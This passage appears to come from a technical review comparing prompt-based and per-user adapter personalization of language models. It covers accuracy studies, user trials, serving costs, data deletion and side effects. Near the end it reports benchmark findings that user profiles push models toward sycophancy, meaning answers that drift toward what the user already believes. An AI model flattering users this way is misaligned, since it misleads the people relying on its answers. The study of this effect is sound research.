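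The two methods that did well both change some weights in response to the user's labels, but changing weights isn't enough. In-Place TTT also updates fast weights, but to predict text, and it stayed near chance. When Wang and colleagues used the same objective in P-TTT, its accuracy with Qwen on UF-P-2 fell from 75.4% to 50.1%. Separately, updating P-TTT's weights at every token instead of once per pair lowered accuracy from the same 75.4% to 59.5%.

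Results on PersonalLLM depend heavily on how the researcher uses the dataset. The shared reward model scores about 50% here, whereas Xu and colleagues reported 89% for theirs (see the section on GPO). The researcher chooses how varied the users are and which of the eight responses to pair, and both choices affect how often the users disagree. So the two figures don't show that one shared model is better than the other.

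Several features of the experiment limit how far these results apply. Both base models have about a billion parameters or fewer. Each user provides only four pairs, which reveal very little about a PersonalLLM user's ten hidden weights, so even a perfect method might not score much above P-TTT's 62%. UF-P tests new prompts but the same types of user as in training, so a model mainly has to identify which of two or four known types a user belongs to. On PersonalLLM, half the test cases come from 20 new users, but the reported accuracy combines them with cases from users seen in training.

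The table also has no row for a model fine-tuned separately on each user's pairs. Wang and colleagues trained such models for three steps per test case but measured only how long the training took. In principle, the labels almost have to affect separate training, because every gap h is zero when DPO training begins on a new adapter, so reversing a user's labels exactly reverses the first gradient step. But an adapter that follows the labels can still overfit to four pairs.

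### Whether larger models have the same problem

The low flip rates come from very small models, and the evidence on larger ones is less direct. Zollo and colleagues varied the labels in prompts for Llama 3 8B, which had no special training for personalization. For each of 1,000 simulated users, the prompt included up to five earlier questions similar to the new one. The model wrote a response, and that user's reward function scored it.

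Showing only the responses the user liked best worked better than showing both liked and disliked ones, so the model gained nothing from the contrast. Disliked responses helped even when the prompt falsely labeled them as liked, probably because stronger models had written all the examples and Llama could imitate their quality. The same responses helped more when the prompt correctly labeled them as disliked, so the labels had some effect.

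*In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* uses synthetic data in which any candidate response can be the preferred one, depending on the user. Off-the-shelf models struggled to use the feedback in their prompts when judging or writing responses. Models with seven or eight billion parameters did better after they were fine-tuned for the task. This counts against Wang and colleagues' suggestion that the difficulty may be intrinsic to in-context learning. Model size and training method probably matter too.

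Four pairs may also be too few to override what a model learned in training. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) tested this outside personalization, with a prompt whose examples give sentences about finance the wrong sentiment labels. The model learned to give the flipped labels, but it needed substantially more examples than it needed to take on a persona. A reward model that has learned to favor helpful responses might similarly need more than four of a user's choices before it ranks those responses lower for that user.

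Large models respond to personal information stated in the prompt, sometimes too strongly. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 models and found that user profiles and retrieved memories made them more likely to agree with the user when they shouldn't. So a large model may react strongly to "Marta dislikes compliments" and still fail to infer that preference from her labeled pairs.

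#### Giving the model someone else's history

The best evidence from large models and real people comes from shopping. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a platform where people watch videos and buy products. The model receives a vague search, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day), the person's history, and the products they looked at before buying one of them. These products number 14 on average, and at least nine that weren't bought are in the same category as the purchase, so the model can't succeed just by finding the only product that fits the search.

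For 500 shopping sessions, Yang and colleagues kept the search and the products fixed and gave each model no history, the person's real history, or a history of the same length from someone else. The table shows how often the model preferred the product the person bought to one they didn't, where guessing gives 50%:

| History in the prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
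| None | 68.3% | 70.8% | 69.1% |
| Another person's | 67.7% | 68.1% | 68.5% |
| The person's own | 79.3% | 83.1% | 79.5% |

The models did no better with another person's history than with none, and GPT-5.2 did almost three points worse. With the user's own history, they scored 11 to 15 points higher than with another person's. These models therefore use something specific to the user, and the extra text alone doesn't explain the gain.

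The gain was much smaller on a harder task, in which the model had to pick the purchased product from the whole set. On a separate sample of 500 sessions, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 24.2% of the time with the true histories and 21.9% with shuffled ones. For Qwen3-235B, the figures were 22.7% and 20.5%. Larger Qwen models did better on this task, with the success rate rising from 18.2% at four billion parameters to 22.8% at 235 billion, but that comparison doesn't show whether the larger models made better use of the history.

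Real purchases also depend on things other than taste, such as a product's quality or price. *Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?* (2025) controls for quality by asking models to rank several people by how much they liked the same product. It also measures each rating relative to the same person's other ratings, so that generous reviewers don't always come first. The 19 off-the-shelf models tested generally did poorly at ranking groups of two to four Amazon reviewers.

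The swapped-history test can't show whether a model distinguishes what a person chose from what they turned down. A history full of running shoes helps predict the next purchase even if the model ignores which pair the person bought and which they only viewed. APeB's records mark whether someone viewed, liked or ordered a product, so a tester could exchange the "viewed" and "ordered" marks on similar products and leave the rest of the history unchanged. This would extend the reversed-label test to large models and real shoppers' histories.

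## Which approach follows individuals better

In the most direct comparison of the two approaches, personalizing through the prompt worked better. Salemi and Zamani tested both on all seven LaMP tasks with the same user histories and measured the improvement over the same model without personal information. On average, adding four items retrieved from the user's history to the prompt improved results by 14.92%, while training an adapter on that history improved them by 1.07%. Doing both improved them by 15.98%.

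Other researchers have found much larger gains from adapters. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in the starting models and in the quality of the prompts the adapters were compared with.

### Retrieval and adapters on the same histories

Salemi and Zamani used FlanT5-XXL in every condition. They tried four ways of choosing items for the prompt: keyword search, the most recent items, similarity of meaning, and RSPG, a system that picks a retrieval method for each question. They trained adapters of rank 8, 16, 32 and 64, with 50 passes over each user's history. To keep users' data private, they trained each adapter on one user's items alone, without the shared first stage that OPPU relies on.

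For two of the tasks, users' histories contain no examples of the task itself, so the adapters learned a different one. In the citation task, the model has to choose which of two papers an author cited, but the history contains the author's own titles and abstracts, so the adapter learned to write an abstract from a title. For tweets, it learned to finish a tweet from its opening words.

The table shows the best of the four adapter ranks, with and without retrieval. The retrieval results are for RSPG, the best retrieval method on every task except scholarly titles. Word overlap is on a 100-point scale.

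| Task | No personalization | Adapter | Four retrieved items | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation choice, accuracy | 50.2% | 50.6% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Film tag, accuracy | 35.9% | 36.0% | 43.0% | 43.1% |
| Product rating, average error in stars | 0.308 | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| News headline, word overlap | 17.6 | 17.8 | 20.3 | 20.4 |
| Scholarly title, word overlap | 47.8 | 47.8 | 48.0 | 48.1 |
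| Email subject, word overlap | 33.5 | 34.3 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Tweet, word overlap | 44.9 | 44.9 | 46.1 | 46.0 |

Citations and emails contribute a large part of retrieval's average gain. Without personal information, the model chose the right citation about half the time, as it would by guessing, so nearly all the useful information came from four of the author's earlier titles. The gain also depends on the retrieval method. With plain keyword search, the average gain is only about 8%, still far more than the adapters achieved, and the results for scholarly titles and tweets are slightly worse than with no personalization.

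The adapters hardly changed the results on most tasks. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, since it would normally have made some results clearly worse. Adding an adapter to retrieval didn't change any accuracy or overlap score by more than half a point. (The paper puts the extra gain at 0.44%, but its own averages imply about 0.9%.)

The adapters' largest relative gain was 2.4%, on email subjects, while retrieving text for the prompt improved those results by 29%. The emails come from a private collection, and Salemi and Zamani suspect that FlanT5 had already seen much of the public data behind the other tasks, which left the adapters less to learn from it. Adapters may therefore help most on private data.

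#### Longer histories

Salemi and Zamani attribute the adapters' weak results mainly to a lack of data per user. For users whose results changed with personalization, they checked whether the change, good or bad, was related to the number of items in the user's history. Adapters tended to help more often when users had longer histories, both overall and in five of the seven datasets. Retrieval tended to help less often overall as histories grew, perhaps because the right items are harder to find in a long record.

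This measure doesn't account for how much each result changed, and it excludes users whose result stayed the same. It suggests that an adapter is more likely to help a user with a long history, but it doesn't show that adapters outperform retrieval at any history length.

Scholarly titles were an exception, with a flat or negative relation. Researchers with long publication lists are often senior, and their coauthors may have done the writing. In 17 of the 18 cases where the adapter made a title worse, the user was not the main author of most of the papers in their history. Salemi and Zamani don't report this share for users whose titles improved, so it may just reflect how common such histories are.

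### Where adapters beat the prompt

Adapters did much better on *PEFT-U* (Clarke, Heng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of questions that people answer differently. It uses existing datasets in which several annotators judged the same text, for instance whether a comment is hateful or a word is funny. Researchers usually keep only the majority's answer, but Clarke and colleagues treated each annotator as a user and tried to predict that person's answers. They kept only tasks on which annotators often disagreed.

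The prompt contained three of the user's past answers, picked at random. Averaged over 13 tasks, the accuracy of a Flan-T5 model was:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three answers in the prompt | 47.9% |
| Learned vectors before the prompt (prompt tuning) | 47.6% |
| LoRA | 59.5% |
| Small extra layers inside the model | 64.4% |

The extra layers had about four times as many trainable parameters as LoRA. When Clarke and colleagues limited each to 111,000 on one hate-speech task, LoRA did better, scoring 66.2% compared with 64.2% for the extra layers.

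Three random examples make a weak prompt because they may have nothing to do with the new question. The comparison also lacks a model fine-tuned on everyone's answers together, so some of the gain may come from learning the task rather than the individual. On one set of emotion labels, accuracy rose from 27.2% with the prompt to 83.7% with the extra layers. A jump that large suggests the prompted model had trouble with the labels themselves, not just with people's different views of them. On a humor task where the prompt already scored 97.1%, training added 0.1 points.

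OPPU also found larger gains from adapters than Salemi and Zamani did. On film tags, for example, OPPU found a gain of 12 points, while they found 0.1. But retrieval still beat OPPU's adapters on most tasks, so the two studies differ more on whether adapters work than on whether they beat retrieval.

### Three possible explanations

The amount of data per user doesn't explain the difference on film tags. Salemi and Zamani's users had tagged 87 films on average, and OPPU's had tagged 56. The number varied widely among Salemi and Zamani's users, so many of them had tagged far fewer than 87. But the adapters in their experiment also did little for headlines and ratings, where users had about 200 items each. In PEFT-U, LoRA beat the prompt even on tasks with fewer than 20 labels per user on average.

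The starting model is a more likely explanation. Much of the success of OPPU's adapters came from the shared first stage, whereas Salemi and Zamani's adapters started from a general model. This can't be the whole explanation either, because Llama 2 adapters helped with film tags even without that stage. Salemi and Zamani had the resources to test only one model, so some of their result may be specific to FlanT5.

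The starting model also determines how well prompting works. Rezk and colleagues put eight of each author's past examples, retrieved by similarity, in the prompts of Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. The task was again to write scholarly titles, with data derived from LaMP:

| Model size | Word overlap, no examples | Word overlap, retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 40.3 | 40.0 |
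| 1.5 billion | 43.8 | 44.0 |
| 3 billion | 44.9 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 45.5 | 48.9 |

The smallest model gained nothing from the examples, while the largest gained more than three points. FlanT5-XXL is larger than any of them but gained only 0.2 points from its four retrieved items. So the benefit of a prompt depends on how well the model uses examples, which newer models generally do better. Stronger models also give adapters a better starting point, but OPPU's adapters have had mixed results with Qwen models.

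Prompts also need tuning for the task. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026), which tests its own method on six LaMP tasks, found that the best number of retrieved items and the value of a written profile vary considerably between tasks. A fixed prompt with three or four items may therefore understate what prompting can do. The paper's method replaces the retrieved text with learned vectors and beats the best version of OPPU by 7.2 points on film tags.

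Whether a task calls for a label or a text is a surprisingly poor predictor of which approach does better. Adapters were far ahead on PEFT-U's label tasks but barely improved results on two of Salemi and Zamani's three. OPPU's adapters beat retrieval on one label task, product ratings, and on one writing task, scholarly titles.

The pattern is inconsistent for ratings. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) studied prompts for a model with fixed weights and found that retrieved past items clearly worked best on the one task with a numerical answer. These items show exactly how generously a user rates, which a written persona tends to leave out. An adapter can learn the same habit, and in OPPU it did so better than retrieval.

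### Preference pairs from real people

All these tasks test whether a model can reproduce a person's texts or labels. A more relevant test for a chat assistant would train a separate DPO adapter on each real person's preference pairs and compare it with a good model given the same pairs in its prompt. Few studies come close to this.

One reason is the lack of data. *PEARL* (2026) describes PRISM as the only public dataset that combines lasting user IDs, profiles, numerical ratings and several responses to each prompt. Only 5,011 of its 27,151 interactions had four responses with clearly different ratings. In the split used for *LoRe* (2025), PRISM users have fewer than four training examples each on average, which is hardly enough to train an adapter. The GPO and FSPO experiments don't make up for this lack, because they included little separate training for individuals.

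#### A blind test with the original participants

The closest study is by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*. They invited PRISM's participants back about two years after the original study, and 530 people from 52 countries talked to four versions of a model without knowing which was which:

- **Base:** Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with no further training.
- **Pooled:** the same model after DPO training on all PRISM participants' preferences.
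- **Personal:** similar training, with ten learned vectors for each participant.
- **Prompted:** an untrained Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters and a description of the participant. Half the participants got a prompt with demographic facts only. For the others, it also contained GPT-4o's summary of their stated preferences, conversations and ratings.

The personal version places the ten vectors before the prompt, like extra words. To let people with few ratings borrow from others, it builds each set of vectors from a shared collection:

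e_u = Σ_k w_{u,k} V_k

The V_k are the same for everyone, and only the weights w_{u,k} belong to user u. Training minimizes

αL_u + (1 − α)L₀

where L_u is the DPO loss with the participant's own vectors and L₀ is the same loss with a generic set, which also serves new users. The constant α balances the two. These are per-user weights in the sense used here, since the w_{u,k} are learned from one person's data, but there are far fewer of them than in a separate adapter.

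Participants picked the best of four first responses, continued all four conversations, and then rated them from 0 to 100. They also named the most they would pay per week for each model, though they didn't actually pay anything.

| Version | Picked after the first response | Rating compared with base | Weekly price compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
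| Base | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

The personal version clearly beat prompting, but the pooled version, which had no information about the individual, achieved three quarters of the same rating gain over the base model. The personal vectors added 1.46 points over the pooled version, a small but statistically significant difference. They were also slightly ahead in the choice of first response, but that lead just missed significance after a correction for multiple tests. When people ranked the models after full conversations, the personal and pooled versions did not differ significantly.

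Pooled training may have done so well because people's questions hint at which answers they prefer. If people who ask about religion tend to like one kind of answer and people who ask about work tend to like another, a shared model can learn both preferences without knowing who is asking. It is unable to suit two people with opposite tastes only when they ask the same thing.

The result for prompting is harder to interpret. Prompts with demographic facts alone averaged 52 points and those with summaries averaged 59, compared with 65 for the personal version. The base model must have averaged about 59 as well, so the summaries made little difference and the demographic facts lowered the score. Nobody tested a prompt with the participant's actual preference pairs.

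Length also affected which responses people picked, with each extra 100 characters multiplying the odds by 1.57. First responses averaged 262 characters with prompting, 306 for the base model and 355 for the two trained versions. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, prompting was no longer significantly worse than the base model in people's choices and rankings. The personal version kept a significant lead over the base model, which they take as evidence of a benefit from individual tailoring, though that lead also includes whatever the model learned from everyone else.

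They caution that they used small open models and didn't optimize the prompts, and that prompting probably works better with the strongest models. Their study is therefore much stronger evidence for training on real people's preferences than for using separate weights for each user instead of prompts.

#### Predicting real people's choices

More studies compare models that only predict a user's preferences. Dong and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each of the five most active annotators of the Reddit summaries, who had labeled about 179,000 pairs in total. The separate models did about as well as a shared one, as expected when people mostly agree. Llama 2 7B performed close to chance when prompted with the three most relevant pairs. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the small model's limited ability to learn from examples, so the result is weak evidence about prompting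 today.

On two synthetic datasets with more disagreement, the separate models clearly beat the shared model. A method that trains one reward model for everyone and learns a vector for each user did best, beating the separate models by up to 6%. PRISM-X's personal version uses the same idea. But the separate models worked better for a simulated user whose tastes matched the majority's only 33% of the time, so learning from other people can make results worse for someone with unusual tastes.

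For new simulated users with 30 to 300 pairs, GPO came close to separate models trained on complete data. It also beat the shared model, even after that model had a further pass of training on the new user's pairs. In tests by Wang and colleagues, with only four pairs per simulated user, changing a few weights also generally worked better than reading the pairs, but the tests did not include a score for separate fine-tuning.

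Real users with few pairs are harder to predict. Rezk and colleagues tested a method that adds a small network for each user on top of a shared language model. With about 100 pairs per new user on the Reddit summaries, it ranked 76.8% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 73.7% for a shared reward model. With about 15 pairs on PRISM, it scored 49.7%, no better than guessing, while the shared model scored 64.5%. None of the personalized methods beat the shared model on PRISM, and the best reached 62.7%. The two datasets differ in more than size, but the results fit the argument that a few labels can't determine many weights.

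Prompting has also worked poorly on PRISM. When Ryan and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B a selection of each user's most informative past choices, it correctly predicted 57.8% of new ones, compared with 54.4% without them. A shared reward model fine-tuned on other people's data reached 63.5%. Adding a written persona to that model's input raised its accuracy to 64.0%, a gain well within the margin of error. On this dataset, learning what people in general prefer has so far improved predictions more than either way of learning about one person.

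### Why the scores can mislead

#### Better ranking without better writing

Across the methods that Rezk and colleagues tested on scholarly titles, the rank correlation between word overlap with the author's real title and each of the usual measures was slightly negative at every model size:

| Measure | Kendall's τ with word overlap |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the reward model | −0.15 to −0.11 |
| Accuracy of the combined score used during writing | −0.16 to −0.02 |
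| Win rate, judged by the reward model that guided the writing | −0.19 to −0.03 |

Values this close to zero mean that a developer would learn almost nothing about the written titles from the other scores. For example, a version of personalized DPO ranked 77.6% of pairs correctly, but its titles scored 40.7 for overlap, barely more than the 40.3 of the smallest Qwen model without personalization. (The paper lists the same DPO result beside every model size, so it can't show how DPO would compare with prompting at seven billion parameters.)

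The win rates are especially misleading because the same reward model guides the writing and scores the result. If it scores some kind of title too highly, the guided model will write more of those titles, and they will receive high scores. With a shared reward model, guided titles had a win rate of 99.9% at the largest size, although word overlap improved by only half a point. With another reward model, the win rate was 99.8% while overlap fell slightly.

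The ranking test may not measure taste very well. Rezk and colleagues took each rejected title from another paper on a similar topic, so a model can often pick the right title by matching it to the abstract. The shared reward model may have reached 85% this way, without knowing the author. This may explain some of the mismatch between ranking and writing.

#### Imitating people instead of pleasing them

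LaMP scores a model on how closely it reproduces what someone wrote, but that may not be what the person wants from an assistant. If Marta writes abrupt emails to suppliers when she is busy, an adapter that imitates her perfectly will be abrupt too, though she might have wanted something more polite. Scoring by word overlap can also penalize a headline the journalist would have preferred to the published one. OPPU and DITTO show that adapters can pick up a person's habits, but only DITTO tested which text people preferred, in a small user study.

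#### Simulated users and model judges

When researchers lack real users, they often simulate them with language models. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) takes its "PRISM" preferences from GPT-4o, which played the participants based on their profiles. Another model first rewrote one response in each pair to suit a particular user, which made the differences clearer than usual. GPT-4o then judged each pair as 50 different users. Real PRISM participants wrote their own questions, so their data doesn't have many users judging the same pair. A method can do well on the simulated preferences by using regularities that the real ones lack.

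Kirk and colleagues tested the reliability of such simulations by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. GPT-4o ranked the four versions in the same overall order as the humans had, but it was much worse at matching individual preferences. When it held its own conversations, its favorite matched the real participant's 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Even when it read the participant's actual conversations, it identified their favorite only 40.1% of the time.

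GPT-4o also picked the first version in its input as the best 44.9% of the time, and the last version only 7.2% of the time. Real people picked the version in each position between 23% and 29% of the time. Averaging over many randomized comparisons cancels this bias, which helps explain how the overall order could be right when most individual judgments were wrong. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer simulators may be better. But a simulation that gets only the average right can't show whether a method follows individuals.

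In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), people rated personalized responses no better than generic ones, while model judges widely rated them better. The study collected 550 conversations from real people and 1,101 human judgments of responses that models had personalized with facts from such conversations. A judge that has been given the personal detail a response is supposed to include may rate the response higher for including it, whether or not it makes the answer more useful.

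#### People who contradict themselves

Real people's labels are also less reliable than simulated ones. In PRISM-X, participants rated and ranked the same four conversations in the same session. They ranked their highest-rated conversation first only 68.8% of the time.

Besides capping every method's score, such inconsistency makes good methods look more alike. Suppose each label matches the person's usual preference with probability q, independently of the others. A method that predicts the usual preference with accuracy a will then have a measured accuracy of

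aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

If users' choices match their usual preferences 85% of the time (q = 0.85), a method that always predicts the usual preference scores 85%. Methods that predict it correctly 90% and 80% of the time score 78% and 71%, so a ten-point difference shrinks to seven. With only a few hundred test pairs, random variation could easily hide that difference.

The same errors affect the history that both approaches learn from. At q = 0.85, the chance that all eight of Marta's labels reflect her usual taste is about 27%. A model given these labels in its prompt may put too much weight on one that doesn't reflect her usual taste, and an adapter trained for too long will fit that label along with the rest.

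## Cost, updating and side effects when serving many users

Personalizing through the prompt adds to the cost of every request. With per-user weights, the developer pays most of the cost during training, but then has to store the weights and run a more complicated serving system.

### What a history in the prompt costs

Including eight preference pairs of 650 tokens each in the prompt adds 5,200 tokens to every request. If a user sends ten messages a day, the server processes 52,000 extra tokens daily for that user.

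Caching avoids most of this. When a transformer reads a token, each layer computes two vectors for it, a key and a value, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. These vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if every prompt opens with the same 5,200 tokens, the server can keep their keys and values and start reading at the first new token. If Marta sends her ten messages in two sittings and the server keeps the cache for each sitting, it reads her pairs twice a day instead of ten times.

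If one token in the prompt changes, the stored vectors for everything after it can't be reused. Instructions that apply to all users should therefore come first, so that one cached copy can be reused for everyone. Marta's fixed pairs or summary come next, and items retrieved for the current question go near the end. Retrieval benefits little from caching because these items change with the question.

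Cached history also takes up a lot of memory. In Llama 2 7B, the keys and values for one token are 2 × 32 × 4,096 numbers, about half a megabyte at two bytes each. Marta's eight pairs take 2.7 GB, roughly 325 times as much as a small adapter:

| Stored for each user | One user | A million users |
|---|---|---|
| Eight pairs as text | about 21 KB | 21 GB |
| Rank-8 adapter | 8.4 MB | 8.4 TB |
| Keys and values for the eight pairs | 2.7 GB | 2.7 PB |

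Some newer models need less cache memory per token. Llama 3 8B, for example, needs a quarter as much because its attention heads share keys and values. Even so, a server can keep these caches only for people who are using it or have just stopped.

### What an adapter costs to train and store

The table uses the Llama 2 7B adapter described earlier, which has about 4.2 million numbers at two bytes each. Larger models need larger adapters. Salemi and Zamani estimate 55 TB for a million rank-8 adapters for their 11-billion-parameter model, compared with 45,000 TB for a million full copies of the model.

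Their experiment used more space than this suggests. They trained 37,560 adapters with ranks from 8 to 64, which took up about 18 TB, or 480 MB each. Even a rank-64 adapter should need less than that, so the total may include other training files. For a platform with 100 million users, they assume 200 MB per adapter, which comes to 20 PB.

Training time depends heavily on how the adapters are trained. Salemi and Zamani used over 10,000 hours on A100 GPUs, or about 16 minutes per adapter counting all their experiments. At that rate, a million users would take about 270,000 GPU-hours. OPPU's two or three training passes take about 20 seconds per user, or about 5,600 GPU-hours for a million users.

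With enough requests, training an adapter takes less computation than rereading a user's history each time. By a rough count, training takes about twice as much computation per token as reading, because the gradients must also pass back through the frozen model. Three training passes, plus one reading by DPO's reference policy, therefore take about as much computation as reading the same text seven times. If the prompt holds the whole history and the server caches nothing, the adapter uses less computation overall after seven requests. If the adapter learns from 200 pairs while the prompt would hold only eight of them, reaching that point takes about 175 requests.

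### Serving different adapters together

GPUs spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, so servers process many users' requests in a batch and use each fetched matrix for all of them. A developer could merge each user's adapter into the base weights in advance, but the server would then need a full copy of the model for each user, and requests from different users couldn't share a batch.

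Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, keep the two parts separate:

xW_u = xW₀ + xA_uB_u

The server multiplies the vectors x from all users by the shared matrix W₀ in one operation. It then computes each user's correction, xA_uB_u, and adds it to that user's result. For a 4,096-wide matrix and rank 8, the correction takes only 0.4% as many multiplications as the shared part. But *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) points out that the server can't compute the corrections in the shared multiplication, because each user has different matrices.

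S-LoRA keeps all the adapters in the server's main memory and copies to the GPU only those that the current batch needs. While that batch runs, the system checks the queue and fetches adapters for the next batch. This let a single GPU serve thousands of adapters, with up to four times the throughput of vLLM, a common serving program that had only basic LoRA support at the time.

Using many different adapters in one batch still slows it down. In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran batches of 256 requests in vLLM and increased the number of different adapters from 8 to 128. The median time to generate one more token for every request rose from 21.91 to 48.82 milliseconds with Llama 3.2 3B, and from 35.72 to 80.04 with Mistral 7B. With Mistral, a 300-token answer would take 24 seconds instead of 11. A service with one adapter per person could have 256 different adapters in a batch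 of this size.

Part of the delay comes from the software. For each adapter, vLLM reserves enough work slots for the whole batch, even if only a few requests use that adapter. When Li and colleagues based the number of slots on the busiest adapter instead, the time spent on adapter computations fell by about 28%.

They also switched adapters off partway through a response and let the base model finish. With both changes, the system handled up to 3.02 times as many requests, while accuracy fell by a relative 2.89% on average. On medical questions, Llama lost 0.63 points when it used the adapter only for the prompt and the first generated token. Losses were larger on mathematics and science questions.

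Those adapters were for tasks, and adapters for individual users may behave differently. Marta's dislike of compliments matters mostly in the first sentence of an answer, but her wish for brevity matters at the end. Li and colleagues also chose the switching point using test questions with known answers for each adapter, which a service wouldn't have for each user.

Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, found that batching adapters of different ranks, and therefore different sizes, makes performance so uneven that operators need more GPUs to meet their response-time targets. Their system moves adapters between GPUs to limit the unevenness. A personalization service could avoid the problem by giving every user's adapter the same rank.

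Storing and finding a million adapters is feasible. Mind Lab built a catalogue of one million and checked a sample of 256 (*MinT*, 2026). Each server loads only a small working set. If an adapter is already on the GPU, the server can use it at once. Otherwise the server has to copy it from main memory or fetch it from shared storage, which can slow down other users' requests. Marta's first message of the day would probably need such a fetch, unless the service started loading her adapter when she opened the app.

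### One measured comparison

Wang and colleagues timed three ways of scoring responses with their small reward models, using four pairs from each user's history. P-TTT, which writes the pairs into fast weights, took 2.4 to 4.7 seconds for a batch of 32 cases. It was 1.70 to 1.83 times as fast as reading the pairs in the prompt, and 6.21 to 9.72 times as fast as fine-tuning for each user.

The fine-tuning figure is a worst case for per-user weights because Wang and colleagues reset and retrained the model for every case, even when two cases came from the same user. A service would train Marta's adapter once and use it for hundreds of requests. The comparison also covers only scoring finished responses, which takes far less time than writing long ones.

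P-TTT's fast weights would also take little storage. Each user's change to a layer is a shared column of numbers times a personal row, so a server needs to store only the row for each user. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the rows total about 19,500 numbers, or 39 KB per user. If the server saved them, the model would not have to reread the pairs for each new question.

### Updating, deleting and changing the model

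#### New users and changing tastes

A new user has no history, so both approaches start from the shared model. With a prompt, the developer can add the user's first choice as soon as it is made, although one choice may not help much. Training an adapter has to wait until there is enough data. Methods such as Profile-to-PEFT generate an adapter from a user profile, which avoids the wait for training but still requires a profile.

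If Marta starts to prefer longer answers, the next prompt can include her latest choice, but her adapter will keep producing short answers until the developer retrains it. Training only on the new data is quick but may erase other things the adapter has learned. Training on the full history again takes more compute each time, and the developer has to drop her old choices or give them less weight.

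Some updates will make answers worse. MinT stores each trained version of an adapter as a fixed revision, so an operator can return to an earlier one. With a text history, the developer can undo a bad update by restoring the old summary or removing the misleading item.

#### Deletion on request

Suppose Marta asks the service to forget an email about a dispute with her landlord. If the service stores her history as text, the developer deletes the email, its entry in the search index and any cached prompt that contains it. The developer also has to rewrite summaries based on the email, because the dispute may still appear in them.

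An adapter doesn't store the email in a separate part, so the reliable way to remove the email's influence is to discard the adapter and train a new one on the remaining history. Any older revisions trained on the email must also be deleted, which leaves the operator fewer versions to restore.

Deleting a whole account is simpler if each adapter learned from one person's data alone, as in Salemi and Zamani's experiment. OPPU's shared first stage, FSPO's meta-training and the borrowed adapter pieces in Per-Pcs all remove some of that separation. If someone who shared pieces of their adapter through Per-Pcs leaves the service, those pieces remain in other users' adapters.

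#### A new base model

An adapter is a correction to the weight matrices of a particular model. Another model's matrices may be a different size, and even if the sizes match, the same correction won't have the same effect. MinT therefore records which base version each adapter belongs to and checks that the versions match before loading the adapter.

A developer who replaces the base model has to retrain every adapter. A user's text history works with the new model immediately. If the shared model was trained to read histories, as in FSPO, the developer has to repeat that training, but only once for all users. Retraining adapters requires the original data, so a service that uses adapters normally has to keep the text as well.

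### Side effects of knowing the user

Information about a user can make answers worse when it is irrelevant to the question. Wang and colleagues (not the group behind P-TTT) measured this in their August 2026 study, *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, using a benchmark called PRISK. They tested 13 models with a user profile, with retrieved conversations, with both and with neither. The profile listed ten attributes, including age, health, emotions and preferences. The conversations were related to the question but contained nothing that helped answer it.

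They looked for three side effects:

- **Irrelevant personalization.** The answer brings in personal details that the question doesn't call for.
- **Preference narrowing.** The answer leaves out options that would have been useful to this user.
- **Sycophantic bias.** The answer drifts toward what the user already thinks.

Averaged over the 13 models, the scores out of 100 were as follows, with higher scores meaning fewer side effects:

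| | No user information | Profile | Retrieved conversations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids irrelevant details | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 |
| Includes useful options | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 |
| Resists sycophancy | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 |

The profile, which was mostly demographic facts, did more harm than the past conversations. In a separate test with three models, a profile lowered accuracy on mathematics, common-sense and general-knowledge questions by up to 4.3%.

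Models differed widely in how well they avoided irrelevant details. With a profile alone, GPT-5.4-mini scored 97.3 on this measure and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12.0. Among the open models, larger ones usually scored higher.

Two of the measures partly penalize personalization. A judge model scored sycophancy by how far an answer moved from the general answer toward the user's preferences, but for some questions users want that shift. The narrowing score counts the useful options in an answer, so a short answer will score lower even if the user prefers short answers. The irrelevant details and the loss of accuracy are harder to justify as personalization.

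When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference stated in the profile, 94.8% of the responses moved to the opposite side. The small reward models in the reversed-label test changed only 14% of their predictions. The models and tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a developer who turns Marta's labels into a written summary may replace a signal the model underuses with one it overuses.

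Wang and colleagues also had five models consider whether the personal information was necessary before answering. With both kinds of information in the prompt, this raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details from 15.6 to 91.0, but its score for including useful options rose only from 30.6 to 38.9. The extra step adds time and tokens to every answer. Leaving the profile out when a question doesn't need it would take less time and fewer tokens, though the system would still have to decide when to do so.

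PRISK changes only the prompt, so its results don't carry over directly to per-user adapters. An adapter has no list of attributes to repeat, but one trained on Marta's emails might mention bakeries in an answer about tax law. If she tends to choose responses that agree with her, DPO will teach the adapter to agree. PRISK's questions could test for these effects by comparing answers with the adapter on and off. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, discussed earlier, compares how prompts and weights affect agreement, but for groups.

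### When many users compete for the same computers

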